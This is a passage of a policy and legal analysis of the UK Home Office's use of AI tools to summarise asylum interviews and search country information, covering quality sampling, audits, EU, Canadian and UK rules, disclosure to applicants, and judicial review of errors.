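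The specialists also make mistakes. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists' ordinary work every two months, but Tuckett found that some units weren't doing so. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of these second-level assessments were satisfactory. That figure covers decisions, not summaries, but the same group of staff reviews both.

A second caseworker who reads the transcript without the summary can't be misled by what the summary omits. If each of two readers independently notices 60% of the missing facts, both will miss only 16% of them ($0.4 \times 0.4$). Real readers are less independent, because a fact that seems trivial to one may seem trivial to the other. The flight-simulator pairs who did no better than individuals shared the same computer aid, so they are a poor guide to a reader who has never seen the model's output.

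Second reviewers find faults in refusals. A Home Office unit reviews a limited number of refusals before the tribunal hears the appeals, and Tuckett reports that 74% of the refusals the unit withdrew in 2024 were wrong or partly flawed. This figure covers only withdrawn refusals, so it doesn't show how many faults the unit missed.

Having a second caseworker decide every claim without a summary would take far more time than the tool saves, but doing this for a random sample would show whether summaries change decisions. The Home Office would also need a comparison group in which neither caseworker had a summary, because two officials often disagree about the same claim. If pairs disagreed in 20% of the comparison cases and in 30% of the cases where one caseworker had used a summary, the ten-point difference would be evidence that the tool influences decisions.

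The applicant is the only person who knows the story without reading the file, so she may notice in seconds an omission that a specialist needs an hour to find. Reading a 500-word summary back to her through an interpreter would take perhaps ten minutes, plus the time to arrange it. As Illingworth observes, she is already allowed to correct the interview record but not to see the summary.

An applicant won't catch every error when an official reads the summary back to her. She may not know that a passing remark about a cousin's militia matters legally, and if she fears the authorities, she may agree with whatever the official reads out. The interpreter may also mistranslate the summary. A lawyer would help with all of this, but few applicants have one. Even so, reading the summary back is probably the cheapest check that can find an omission before the decision. The legal opinion for Open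 Rights Group adds that outsiders could use the applicants' corrections to see how accurate the tool is.

### How much a sample can show

Dip samples take little work because they cover few files. The Home Office used to aim to sample 3.5% of asylum decisions, but according to Tuckett it has cut the target to 2%. Reviewers can mark a decision down for serious omissions in how the caseworker considered the claim, but they don't assess the summary itself.

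A sample can reveal that an error exists, measure how common it is or show whether it is getting worse, and each takes a different number of checks. Take an error that occurs in 2% of summaries, such as confusing the applicant with a relative. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen summaries include at least one case is $1 - 0.98^n$. For that to reach 95%,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

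so it takes 149 checks. This assumes that reviewers recognise the error whenever they meet it. If they notice only half the cases, as may well happen with omissions, it takes 299.

To find out whether a tool is getting worse takes more. Suppose the failure rate had been 9% and the Home Office wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing had changed. It would need

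$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.91} + 0.84\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88}}{0.12 - 0.09}\right)^2 \approx 770$$

checks. A sample of 203, the number of live summaries checked by July 2026, would have an 80% chance of revealing a rise only if the rate had reached about 15%. And 770 is enough only if the 9% is known exactly. To compare two samples, such as one before and one after a software update, the Home Office would need about 1,640 in each.

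The 203 checks provide even less evidence about any one language or nationality. If a model often misunderstands transcripts from one group, the errors may hardly affect the overall rate. The table shows how easily a random sample of 203 would miss an error that affects one in ten of a group's summaries.

| Group's share of applicants | Expected checks | Chance of seeing no case of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
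| 25% | 51 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 12% |
| 4% | 8 | 43% |
| 2% | 4 | 66% |

Finding failures in a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often they happen. If four of 20 summaries for applicants of one nationality failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The Home Office couldn't tell from this sample whether the tool worked better or worse for that nationality than for everyone else.

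The Home Office could learn much more by choosing the sample differently. Checking 29 summaries gives a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one in ten. Checking 29 from each of the 20 most common languages would take 580 checks, and the Home Office could still estimate the overall error rate for those languages by weighting each one by its share of applicants. At 72 minutes a check, that is about 700 hours. On the lowest estimate, ACS produced 20,000 summaries in its first three months, which would have saved about 7,700 hours if each summary saved 23 minutes, as in the pilot. A sample that covers the main languages would therefore take less than a tenth of the time saved. This is the clearest improvement available to the Home Office, and I would not accept the staff time required as a reason for refusing it.

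### Logs, audits and narrower tools

Without a log, the Home Office may be unable to correct the errors that reviewers find. If they discover that ACS has been misreading one country's calendar, someone has to work out which claims it affected. That requires a record of each use, including the summary, the prompt and the model version. The legal opinion also calls for a record of each step the caseworker took. This can show that she never opened the transcript, though it can't prove that she read a page she had open.

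A log of the official tools would not record text that caseworkers pasted into ChatGPT or Copilot. The log would also need to be kept long after a refusal, because the applicant may need the summary for an appeal.

Independent auditors can question the standard for passing as well as the results. At present the Home Office decides what counts as a failure, picks the summaries, marks them and releases the figures when somebody asks. It could mark itself too generously, and it has already counted more of its ordinary decisions as satisfactory than the inspectors did. Tuckett also reports that the Home Office had asked ministers to approve a new way of publishing its quality data, which would rename most unsatisfactory decisions "correct decisions with errors".

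An auditor should also check summaries written by people. The legal opinion criticises the Home Office for not saying how accurate ACS must be, and quotes a government AI team that asks whether to compare a tool with an expert or an average worker. If caseworkers' notes left out important facts as often as ACS does, its 22% failure rate would be a weaker argument against it. Open Rights Group wants the Chief Inspector, who produced the figures on ordinary decisions, to investigate both tools.

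The last option is to give the model less to do. The legal opinion suggests an index that, instead of retelling what happened, would list the paragraphs where the applicant describes being tortured. An index can also leave out a paragraph, but it can't reword one, and it sends the caseworker to the applicant's own answers. For country information, the opinion suggests that the Home Office could put better headings in its CPINs and let people search them, instead of giving caseworkers generated text.

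It also suggests using AI only for claims that are clearly going to succeed. An omission would seldom hurt those applicants, but someone first has to decide which claims are clear, and the Home Office doesn't reliably handle easy grants well. One of its teams reviewed 47 grants in 2025 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. An index seems better because it doesn't require sorting the applicants first.

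### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets strict requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Point 7(c) of its Annex III covers systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define "assistance" broadly to include early steps, such as analysing an interview or country information. The Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but a tool like ACS in an EU country would be classed as high-risk by default.

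A system that would otherwise count as high-risk under the EU AI Act could be exempt under Article 6(3) if it only does preparatory work. The Commission's examples include systems that transcribe interviews, translate the transcripts or write neutral summaries for the file. A system loses the exemption if it goes further, for instance by adding things the applicant didn't say, assessing credibility or connecting the account to the legal test. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies.

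Under the draft, a tool that only summarises would usually escape the high-risk rules. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, where the Commission says that a system is high-risk if it prioritises issues, and that a filing tool must not label documents as more or less useful or leave any out. A model that reduces 50 pages to one has to make the same kind of selection among the applicant's answers, treating some as more useful and leaving others out. The Commission refers to "neutral, non-prioritised summaries" in a passage on lie detectors, but it's doubtful that such summaries exist.

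The Commission says that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to be involved. This weakens a similar defence it could offer for the exemption, that the transcript stays in the file, where the caseworker can read it. A better defence is that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so a tool meant to be neutral would keep the exemption even if it sometimes invents a doctor's visit. That may be correct as law, but an applicant then can't judge the tool's accuracy from the exemption.

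A country information tool could be high-risk or exempt, depending on what it does. The Commission treats a system that points an official to general legal provisions and internal guidelines as preparatory, but a system that uses the facts of a live claim to prioritise or challenge evidence is high-risk. An assistant that summarised the interview, searched the country notes and helped to analyse eligibility would count as one system, and it would not be exempt just because some of its parts were harmless.

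These guidelines were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Even a final version won't be binding until the EU's Court of Justice affirms it, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. These requirements are sensible, but they mostly help with errors that people can see. In the flight simulations, training people about automation bias didn't help them notice omissions. Article 14 doesn't require two people to confirm a summary. It requires this only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, and the law can waive that rule for asylum and migration.

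Other parts of the Act would help more. High-risk systems must record logs automatically, and the authorities using them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an appeal that takes over a year.

None of these requirements applies yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start of the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Under the amended text published by the European Union, systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An asylum authority that launches a high-risk tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the requirements apply.

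### Canada's directive and the UK Playbook

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, has a wider definition. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, where a department uses it for decisions about clients or related assessments. A summary of an applicant's evidence assists the official's judgment, so a tool that only summarises is probably covered, though a department could argue that summarising evidence isn't assessing it. The Canadian immigration department seemed to draw a similar distinction when it said it hadn't used generative AI to make or recommend its decision on the health scientist.

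Before using a covered system, a department must complete and publish an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. It must also test the system for bias and monitor its results. Experts must review systems at the second level or above, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. That last requirement changes nothing for a summarising tool, because a human already makes the decision. The testing, expert review and published assessment could reveal that summaries leave things out, if somebody compares them with the originals.

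The UK government's AI Playbook, first published in February 2025, has the widest coverage, since it applies to government use of AI in general, including ACS and APS, but it has the least force because it is guidance, not legislation. Its ten principles include keeping meaningful human control at the right stage and having the right assurance, which means that a department measures how far it can trust a system and shows the results. The passages quoted in the legal opinion call for documented review processes and a board to oversee them, but they don't specify that a department should compare summaries with transcripts, or how many it should check.

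Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and that its explanation referred to the pilots. The pilots ended in December 2024, before the Playbook existed, so the explanation is fair for them. It doesn't cover the launch of ACS 14 months after the Playbook was published, or what happened to APS. The Home Office had been testing APS in April 2026 as part of an ongoing evaluation. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August the minister had confirmed that the testing had stopped, while caseworkers went on using the tool.

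## Telling applicants that a model was used

An asylum applicant is well placed to correct a summary of her interview, but she is unlikely to ask for the summary unless she knows it exists. An authority could tell her several things about the model, which are useful for different purposes.

| What the authority discloses | What the applicant could do | UK practice in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
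| That it used a tool | Ask to see the output | Doesn't specifically tell applicants |
| What the tool produced in her case | Compare it with the transcript and correct it | Doesn't share it |
| How the tool works and how often it errs | Argue about how far anyone should trust it | Has published a pilot evaluation but not the prompt |
| Which sources the tool drew on | Check that they support the answer, and look for what it missed | Publishes CPINs, but not what APS found for a particular case |

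In an invented case, a shopkeeper tells his interviewer that he twice reported death threats to the police, who sent him away. The summary leaves out both visits, and the refusal letter says only that the police in his country can protect people. He would probably assume that the caseworker knew about the visits and thought them unimportant. If he saw the summary, he would realise that the caseworker might have missed them, and he could point to his answers in the transcript.

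A notice that the Home Office had used ACS would only give an applicant a reason to ask for the summary. If the Home Office also published a failure rate of 22%, he would learn only that his summary had the same 22% chance of failing as everyone else's. The rate is more useful to inspectors, MPs and judges, who have to decide how far to trust the tool in general. A list of the passages APS found could help his lawyer. If the passages described the police in the capital but not in his province, the lawyer could send the Home Office evidence about the police there.

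### What authorities tell applicants

Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, wrote in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told" that AI has played a part in their claims. Her predecessor, Norris, had told Parliament in April that the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

The word "specifically" does not rule out a general notice. The Home Office's privacy notice *Borders, immigration and citizenship* covers people who claim asylum, but the October 2023 version came out seven months before the first ACS pilot, so nobody could have learned about the tool from it.

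The department has told the public somewhat more. It published its evaluation of the pilots, but released the results of the live checks only in response to freedom-of-information requests. It refused to release the prompt because of concerns about cyber security and abuse, and said the training data belonged to the companies that made the models. According to Open Rights Group, the department released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. A spokesperson told WIRED the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026).

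Since February 2024, UK government departments have also had to describe tools like these in a public register of algorithms. In late October 2026, the Home Office's only entry concerned visitor visas. Illingworth reports that the department says it began developing the tools before the requirement took effect and is completing the records "retrospectively". That might excuse a short delay, but every caseworker had had access to APS for 15 months.

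Other public bodies have registered summarising tools, including the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate. The register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, also lists a tool that summarises barring referrals, which are reports that someone may be unsafe to work with children or vulnerable adults. Those summaries have citations linked to the source material, which the pilot version of ACS lacked. An entry for ACS would contain nothing about an applicant's own case, but her lawyer would know from it what to ask for.

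Canada's immigration department went further than the Home Office in at least one case by putting a notice about generative AI on the health scientist's refusal. Her lawyer asked how anyone who had verified the job description could have believed it matched his client (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The notice did not include the generated text, so she could not check what the officer had verified.

It is unclear which applicants get this notice. The notice is also hard to reconcile with IRCC's briefing note for ministers. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* stated that the department did not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making" on applications. Either the rule changed, or the department doesn't think that using generated text to process an application counts as supporting the decision.

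Many people whose applications the department refuses also receive the officer's decision notes. The Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals* lists visitors, students, workers and most applicants for permanent residence as recipients, but not people who apply on humanitarian grounds. The department sometimes removes parts of the notes. Applicants can use the notes to find a false fact that the officer relied on, but they are much less likely to find out from them about something the officer never saw.

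Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, which hears most of the country's asylum claims, said its internal policies prohibit the use of AI when preparing and deciding cases. It said this when announcing a practice notice that took effect on 7 September 2026. If staff follow these policies, the Board has no such use of AI to disclose to applicants.

In the United States, a 2024 White House memorandum required federal agencies to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 dropped this requirement but kept human review and appeals for high-impact uses where appropriate. A lawyer can learn from DHS's public inventory of AI tools that a tool exists, but not whether an officer used it in a particular client's case. In the Netherlands, IND keeps the original answers that applicants enter on a tablet, so a lawyer who suspects a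 translation error can compare them with the Dutch text.

### The right to answer the case against you

English common law requires public authorities to act fairly, and a person often can't respond properly to an authority without knowing what counts against them. In Doody (1993), a case about life prisoners, the House of Lords held that fairness will very often require telling the person "the gist of the case which he has to answer". The Court of Appeal applied this principle to immigration in Balajigari (2019). The Home Office had refused to let people settle in the UK because their tax returns did not match the earnings they had declared. The court held that the Home Office should have told them it suspected dishonesty and let them respond before it decided.

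The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson make the fullest argument that this duty covers ACS and APS, in a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. They conclude that applicants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how, and to receive what the AI generates. They think the argument is strongest for ACS, because it summarises sensitive information that the applicant provided and can correct. In their view, the Home Office's failure to tell applicants is likely to be unlawful.

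Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned the opinion, and no court is known to have ruled on its arguments. The group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* calls for an immediate ban on the tools. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that the group expects the opinion to open the way to challenges by applicants. The barristers, however, accept that an authority can lawfully use AI in asylum cases with proper safeguards, and they doubt that the government's AI Playbook as a whole legally binds the Home Office. They worked from public information, whereas a court would also hear the department's evidence about how caseworkers use the tools.

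Two of the cases they cite show how far the duty can reach. In Eisai (2008), NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, had used a spreadsheet model to judge whether a company's Alzheimer's drug was good value. The company wanted to test the model, but NICE offered a read-only copy. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version, because the company could not otherwise test how reliable the model was. In Ames (2018), the High Court found fault with the Legal Aid Agency for not disclosing the calculator behind a fee offer to barristers.

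The Home Office could reply that those calculations fed directly into the decision, whereas a caseworker decides an asylum claim on the transcript. The evidence in the transcript is the applicant's own account, which she has had a chance to correct, so the summary gives her nothing new to respond to.

That reply works if the caseworker has read the transcript closely. If the caseworker relied on a false sentence in the summary, the applicant lost her claim partly because of something she never said and never had a chance to deny. She can't find out which happened without seeing the summary. If a court made her prove that the caseworker relied on the summary before letting her see it, she would need evidence that only the Home Office holds. This is the best reason to think the barristers are right about ACS summaries. Their claim that applicants must also learn how the Home Office uses the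 tools is less certain, because a general explanation would seldom give an individual anything to respond to.

### Asking for a copy

Applicants may not need to win that argument, because UK data protection law already gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. An ACS summary consists largely of facts about the applicant. She can ask for everything the Home Office holds on her, so she doesn't need to know that the summary exists.

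An exemption lets the Home Office withhold data where releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The government had to amend an earlier version after Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, challenged it in court. *Immigration exemption*, a guide from the data protection regulator (ICO), gives the example of a refused asylum seeker who asks for all their personal information in order to appeal. In the example, the Home Office has no reason to withhold anything, because it is not investigating the person and holds no confidential intelligence about them. The barristers can't foresee how the exemption could apply to ACS.

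In YS (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The EU Court held that the facts about them in the notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. On that reasoning, an applicant could get a summary of what she said at her interview, but perhaps not a model-generated draft explaining why her claim fails.

A bigger problem is that the summary may arrive after the deadline to appeal, even if the applicant asks for it on the day of the refusal. The Home Office normally has a month to answer such a request, and up to two months longer if the request is complex, but a refused applicant usually has 14 days to appeal. The summary could still help at the hearing, which may be more than a year away. The request will also fail if the department has not kept the summary. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office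 logs all the questions caseworkers put to APS. If the log links a question to a particular claim, the question might also be the applicant's personal data.

The law also lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. The shopkeeper could therefore ask the Home Office to include his visits to the police in the summary, although the department might answer that a summary has to leave most things out. A correction matters most before the decision, when he is least likely to know that a summary exists.

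The barristers argue that the Home Office breaches data protection law if ACS produces an inaccurate summary, if applicants aren't told it will be used, or if they can't see and correct the output. Their point about access is strong. Their point about telling applicants is more open to dispute, because the law requires an organisation to explain why it uses people's data, but not necessarily to name each piece of software. The Home Office could argue that "deciding your asylum claim" is explanation enough. The barristers would answer that the law also requires the Home Office to use data transparently, and that few applicants would guess from those words that a language model summarises their interview.

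### Equality

Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes, religions and other protected groups. The barristers say they can't be satisfied that the Home Office has met this duty because it has not published its equality assessment. Alsherif and Deen go too far when they say that the department can't demonstrate compliance without a published assessment. Norris told Parliament that the department completed equality assessments for both tools before the pilots, and it could show these to a court without publishing them. He also said it intended to publish an updated version once both tools were in operation, but Illingworth found that it had still not done so by 23 October 2026.

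A court would want to know what the assessment contains. In Bridges (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, which the court thought understandable, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty.

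The Home Office's position on training data is similar, but the training data matters less because the Home Office can test ACS directly by swapping details in old transcripts. If it has not done so, and has not followed up the pilot's limited check for bias, Bridges is a serious problem for it. Publishing the assessment would show whether it has done either.

### When a summary counts as a decision

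EU data protection law gives people extra rights when an organisation makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision seriously affects them. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and can normally insist that a human review it. These extra rights would seem not to apply when an official signs every decision.

In SCHUFA (2023), the EU Court considered a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, the agency argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had decided. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules on automated decisions by having one organisation calculate the score and another sign the refusal.

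The Home Office defends ACS in much the same way, saying that the software prepares material and a person decides. But in SCHUFA, a low credit score led the lender to refuse in almost every case. An ACS summary doesn't rate the applicant or recommend an answer, and two caseworkers could read the same one and reach opposite decisions. A plain summary probably isn't an automated decision under this ruling, even if it influences the caseworker. A tool that labelled accounts "inconsistent" or "low credibility" would be much closer to a score.

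UK courts can take account of the ruling but need not follow it, as with any EU judgment made since 2021. Under UK rules, which Parliament rewrote in 2025, a decision is automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. A caseworker who reads the transcript and writes the reasons is clearly involved enough. One who reads only the summary before signing a refusal might not be, but the applicant would have difficulty proving that the caseworker read nothing else.

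If a summary did count as an automated decision in the EU, the applicant could rely on Dun and Bradstreet Austria (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because a credit company's automated check rated her credit as too poor. The EU Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit company had used her data to rate her. The company could not just give her a mathematical formula, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would weigh its interests against hers.

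An authority can't explain a language model's summary by listing billions of parameters, but it could disclose the prompt, change an answer in the transcript and show how the summary changes. For most applicants, though, the ordinary right to a copy is more useful, because it applies whether or not the summary counts as a decision. With a copy, the shopkeeper can show that the model left out his visits to the police, even if he doesn't know why.

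### Sources and the AI Act

Access to sources has stronger support in EU asylum law. In August 2025 the EU Court ruled on the cases of two Bangladeshi men whose claims Italy had rejected in a fast-track procedure because its law listed Bangladesh as a safe country. The Court held that both the applicant and the judge must have sufficient access to the sources behind such a listing, since otherwise the applicant can't challenge it and the judge can't review it.

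The ruling concerns lists of safe countries and does not address software. But if an authority based a listing on a model's summary of country reports, it could hardly satisfy the ruling by disclosing only the summary. Someone would also need access to the reports to see what the summary left out.

By this standard, the UK does quite well on country information. Anyone can read a CPIN and its footnotes, so a lawyer can find an exception missing from an APS answer without seeing the answer. Secrecy about APS is therefore less harmful than secrecy about ACS, but only if the refusal letter names the right document, and the Moroccan woman's letter apparently named one that never existed.

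The EU's AI Act contains two duties that would help applicants directly. An authority must tell people if it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither duty requires the authority to hand over a model-written summary, and neither applies if the tool falls outside the high-risk category because it only prepares material.

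The Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but systems for asylum, migration, border control and law enforcement go into a section that the public can't see. An asylum applicant therefore could not look up the software that assessed her evidence, the way a rejected job applicant could look up the software that screened her CV. Secrecy makes some sense for a system that detects smuggling routes, but much less for a tool that summarises interviews. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. Johari observes that the deal to postpone them came a few months after the European Commission announced a forum to speed up the use of AI in migration.

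### The case for not telling applicants

The Home Office's main argument is that ACS is only "an aid to case working", as Norris put it. But an interpreter is also an aid, and applicants know when there is one. They can complain during the interview that they don't understand the interpreter, and have someone check the recording afterwards. The Home Office allows this because an interpreter's mistake can damage a claim even though the interpreter decides nothing, and so can a model's.

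The applicant can get the full interview record, which is more valuable to her than the summary. She can use it to correct what the interviewer or interpreter got wrong, but it doesn't show her what the caseworker read first or which of her answers the summary left out.

Disclosure would cost something, but sending the summary with a refusal letter would cost very little, since the text already exists. Reading it back before the decision would cost more. The barristers cite a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs around £4,000. Suppose that ten minutes of a caseworker's and an interpreter's time costs £10. Reading back the summary would pay for itself if it prevented one appeal in

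$$\frac{4{,}000}{10} = 400$$

cases. If arranging the call raised the cost to £40, it would have to prevent one in 100. Nobody has measured how many appeals it would prevent, but a small trial could.

Canadian experience suggests that any fear in the department that every refused applicant would blame the software is exaggerated. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* describes Haghshenas, in which an applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit because the officer had used Chinook, a program that helps officers process applications. The court held that whether a decision is reasonable doesn't depend on whether AI was used. An applicant who learned only that the Home Office had used ACS would probably get no further with a similar argument. One who could point to a missing answer would have a much better case,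 and the Home Office should want to know about it.

Applicants might game the system if they knew what the prompt asked for, for example by rehearsing dates. But the Home Office already publishes its guidance on assessing credibility, which would be more useful to a liar, and honest applicants would also benefit from knowing that dates matter. Keeping the prompt secret gives limited protection anyway, since Illingworth was able to write his own version, answer the interview questions himself and run the model a hundred times. The risk of gaming could at most justify withholding the prompt, not hiding from an applicant that the Home Office summarised her interview or what the summary says, because by then she has already given her answers.

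A better objection is that caseworkers' private notes on a transcript also leave things out, and the Home Office doesn't routinely send those to applicants. Officials need some room to work out their thoughts in writing. But unlike notes of what a caseworker has already noticed, an ACS summary can influence what she looks for in the evidence before she has read it.

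## How courts and tribunals review errors

The shopkeeper whose summary leaves out his visits to the police may never learn why the caseworker overlooked them. That may not matter much if he can appeal, because he can tell a judge that he went to the police twice and they sent him away, and the judge decides whether to believe him. If he can only ask a court whether the refusal was lawful, he has to show that the caseworker made an error, and his best evidence may be the summary, which he may never have seen.

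### Deciding the claim again

A merits appeal can correct an error that nobody has found. The First-tier Tribunal judge decides whether the applicant needs protection at the time of the hearing, so it makes no difference whether the caseworker missed the police visits, disbelieved them or thought them unimportant.

In judicial review, the court asks whether the official followed the law, considered the relevant evidence and reasoned rationally. A refusal that passes this test stands even if the judge would have granted asylum. If the refusal fails, the court normally sends the claim back to the Home Office, which can refuse it again for better reasons.

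Appeals correct bad summaries more reliably than bad translations. The judge can read the interview record, so a false sentence in an ACS summary does little damage unless the refusal letter repeats it. But an interpreter's mistake is part of the record. Unless someone checks the audio, the judge reads the same wrong word as the caseworker, and the Home Office's representative can question the applicant about the resulting contradiction.

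Applicants also have to wait for a hearing and know what to say there. Bell (2026), in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)*, puts the average wait at 61 weeks. In the Justice Committee's *Immigration and asylum appeals* (2026), a transcript of evidence to MPs, a solicitor representing the Law Society cites the Society's finding that 63% of people have no access to local legal aid. Bell points out that judges must consider obvious human rights arguments that an appellant hasn't raised. That helps people without lawyers, but they still have to know which facts to mention.

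The Home Office can block an appeal by certifying a claim as clearly unfounded, but only if the claim could not succeed before a tribunal on any legitimate view of the facts. The shopkeeper could therefore challenge a certificate by showing only that a judge who knew about the police visits might reasonably decide in his favour.

### Mistakes of fact in judicial review

British courts examine asylum decisions more closely than most other decisions. In Bugdaycay (1987), the House of Lords required "the most rigorous examination", which lawyers call anxious scrutiny. In YH (Iraq) (2010), the Court of Appeal said that an official's reasons must show proper consideration of everything that might help the applicant. A letter telling the shopkeeper to rely on the police, without mentioning that he had already tried, does not meet this standard, whatever caused the omission.

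A court can also set aside a decision because the official got a fact wrong. The main authority is E v Home Secretary (2004), which concerned two asylum seekers, from Egypt and Afghanistan. New reports on their countries had appeared after their tribunal hearings but before the tribunal issued its decisions. The Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if it causes unfairness, and set out four ordinary requirements:

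- There was a mistake about an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on a point was available.
- The correct fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
- Neither the applicant nor their advisers were responsible for the mistake.
- The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

The court drew these requirements from a case in which the decision-maker lacked important evidence, as might happen when a summary omits it. A woman had applied for compensation, saying that a burglar had raped her. A police doctor's report contained findings consistent with part of her account, but the compensation board never saw it, and police witnesses gave the board the impression that the medical evidence didn't support her. The House of Lords found this unfair without having to decide that anyone was at fault.

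The table applies the requirements to errors from earlier examples.

| Error | Can the applicant verify it? | Can he show that it affected the reasoning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The summary says the teacher saw the car | Yes, in the transcript | Yes, if the refusal letter repeats it |
| The summary omits the shopkeeper's visits to the police | Yes, in the transcript | Perhaps, if the letter makes no sense in light of the visits |
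| The APS answer omits the exception for people who host worship | Yes, in the CPIN | Perhaps, if the letter relies only on the general conclusion |
| The interpreter gives the wrong word for a relative | Only with the audio and a translator, whom the Home Office may dispute | Yes, if the letter relies on the contradiction |
| The summary opens with a failing shop instead of a death threat | No, because every statement is true | Hardly ever |

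The last row is the clearest example of an error that judicial review may not correct. The summary misled the caseworker about what mattered, but the applicant can't point to a fact that the caseworker got wrong. A tribunal judge who hears the applicant's full account can give the threat more weight.

Courts usually decide a judicial review on the evidence the official had, but they accept new evidence to show what the official had. A copy of the summary should qualify, if the applicant can get one.

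### Canada, the United States and the European Union

All four systems give most asylum applicants a chance to have someone reconsider the facts. They differ more in what happens after that.

| System | Who can reconsider the facts | What a higher court asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | The First-tier Tribunal, unless the Home Office has certified the claim | Was there an error of law, including an unfair mistake of fact? |
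| Canada | The Refugee Appeal Division for most refused claimants, mainly on the existing record | Was the decision reasonable? |
| United States | An immigration judge, after an asylum officer refers the claim | Would any reasonable adjudicator have to reach the opposite finding? |
| EU | A court or tribunal of first instance | This depends on the country |

Canadian courts apply Vavilov (2019), in which the Supreme Court told judges to start with the official's own reasons and ask whether they are logical and fit the law and the evidence. A decision may be unreasonable if the official ignored or fundamentally misunderstood important evidence. The government's lawyers can't add missing reasons later, so they can't argue in court that the official must have considered a fact she never mentioned. In Bista (2026), which Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* describes, a judge sent back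 a study-permit refusal because the minister's counsel could not supply reasons that the visa officer had left out.

American courts defer much more. By statute, an immigration judge's findings of fact stand unless the evidence would compel any reasonable adjudicator to disagree, and the court looks only at the administrative record. In Urias-Orellana v. Bondi (2026), an immigration judge believed a Salvadoran man who said that armed men had threatened him after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers, but found that this did not amount to persecution. The Supreme Court held that courts must also defer to the immigration authorities on whether the facts amount to persecution, even when nobody disputes the facts.

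Under this test, a faulty summary could change a finding without giving a court grounds to reverse it. If the evidence, including the fact the summary left out, would support either outcome, a court can't find that it compels the one the applicant wants. The summary would probably be outside the record as well. Most of the protection against such errors therefore comes from the hearing before the immigration judge, which some applicants may now lose because of the 2026 rule on referrals without interview.

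In the EU, by contrast, the Asylum Procedures Regulation requires at least one court to examine both the facts and the law in full, as they stand when it decides. This applies to applications lodged since 12 June 2026, though the previous directive contained much the same rule. Applicants get between two weeks and a month to appeal in ordinary cases, but only five to ten days after some kinds of rejection, including many made under accelerated procedures. These short deadlines are the weak point, because an applicant with five days may not discover what to show the court.

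### Interpreter errors as a precedent

Judges have long dealt with errors in how an applicant's words reach the official who decides. In Mohammadian (2001), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that interpreting at a refugee hearing must be continuous, precise, competent, impartial and contemporaneous. A claimant whose interpreter didn't meet this standard doesn't have to prove that the errors affected the result, but must object at the first opportunity when it is reasonable to expect an objection. Mohammadian lost because he had not complained at the hearing. Later Canadian decisions have added that interpreting need only be adequate, not perfect, so trivial errors don't count.

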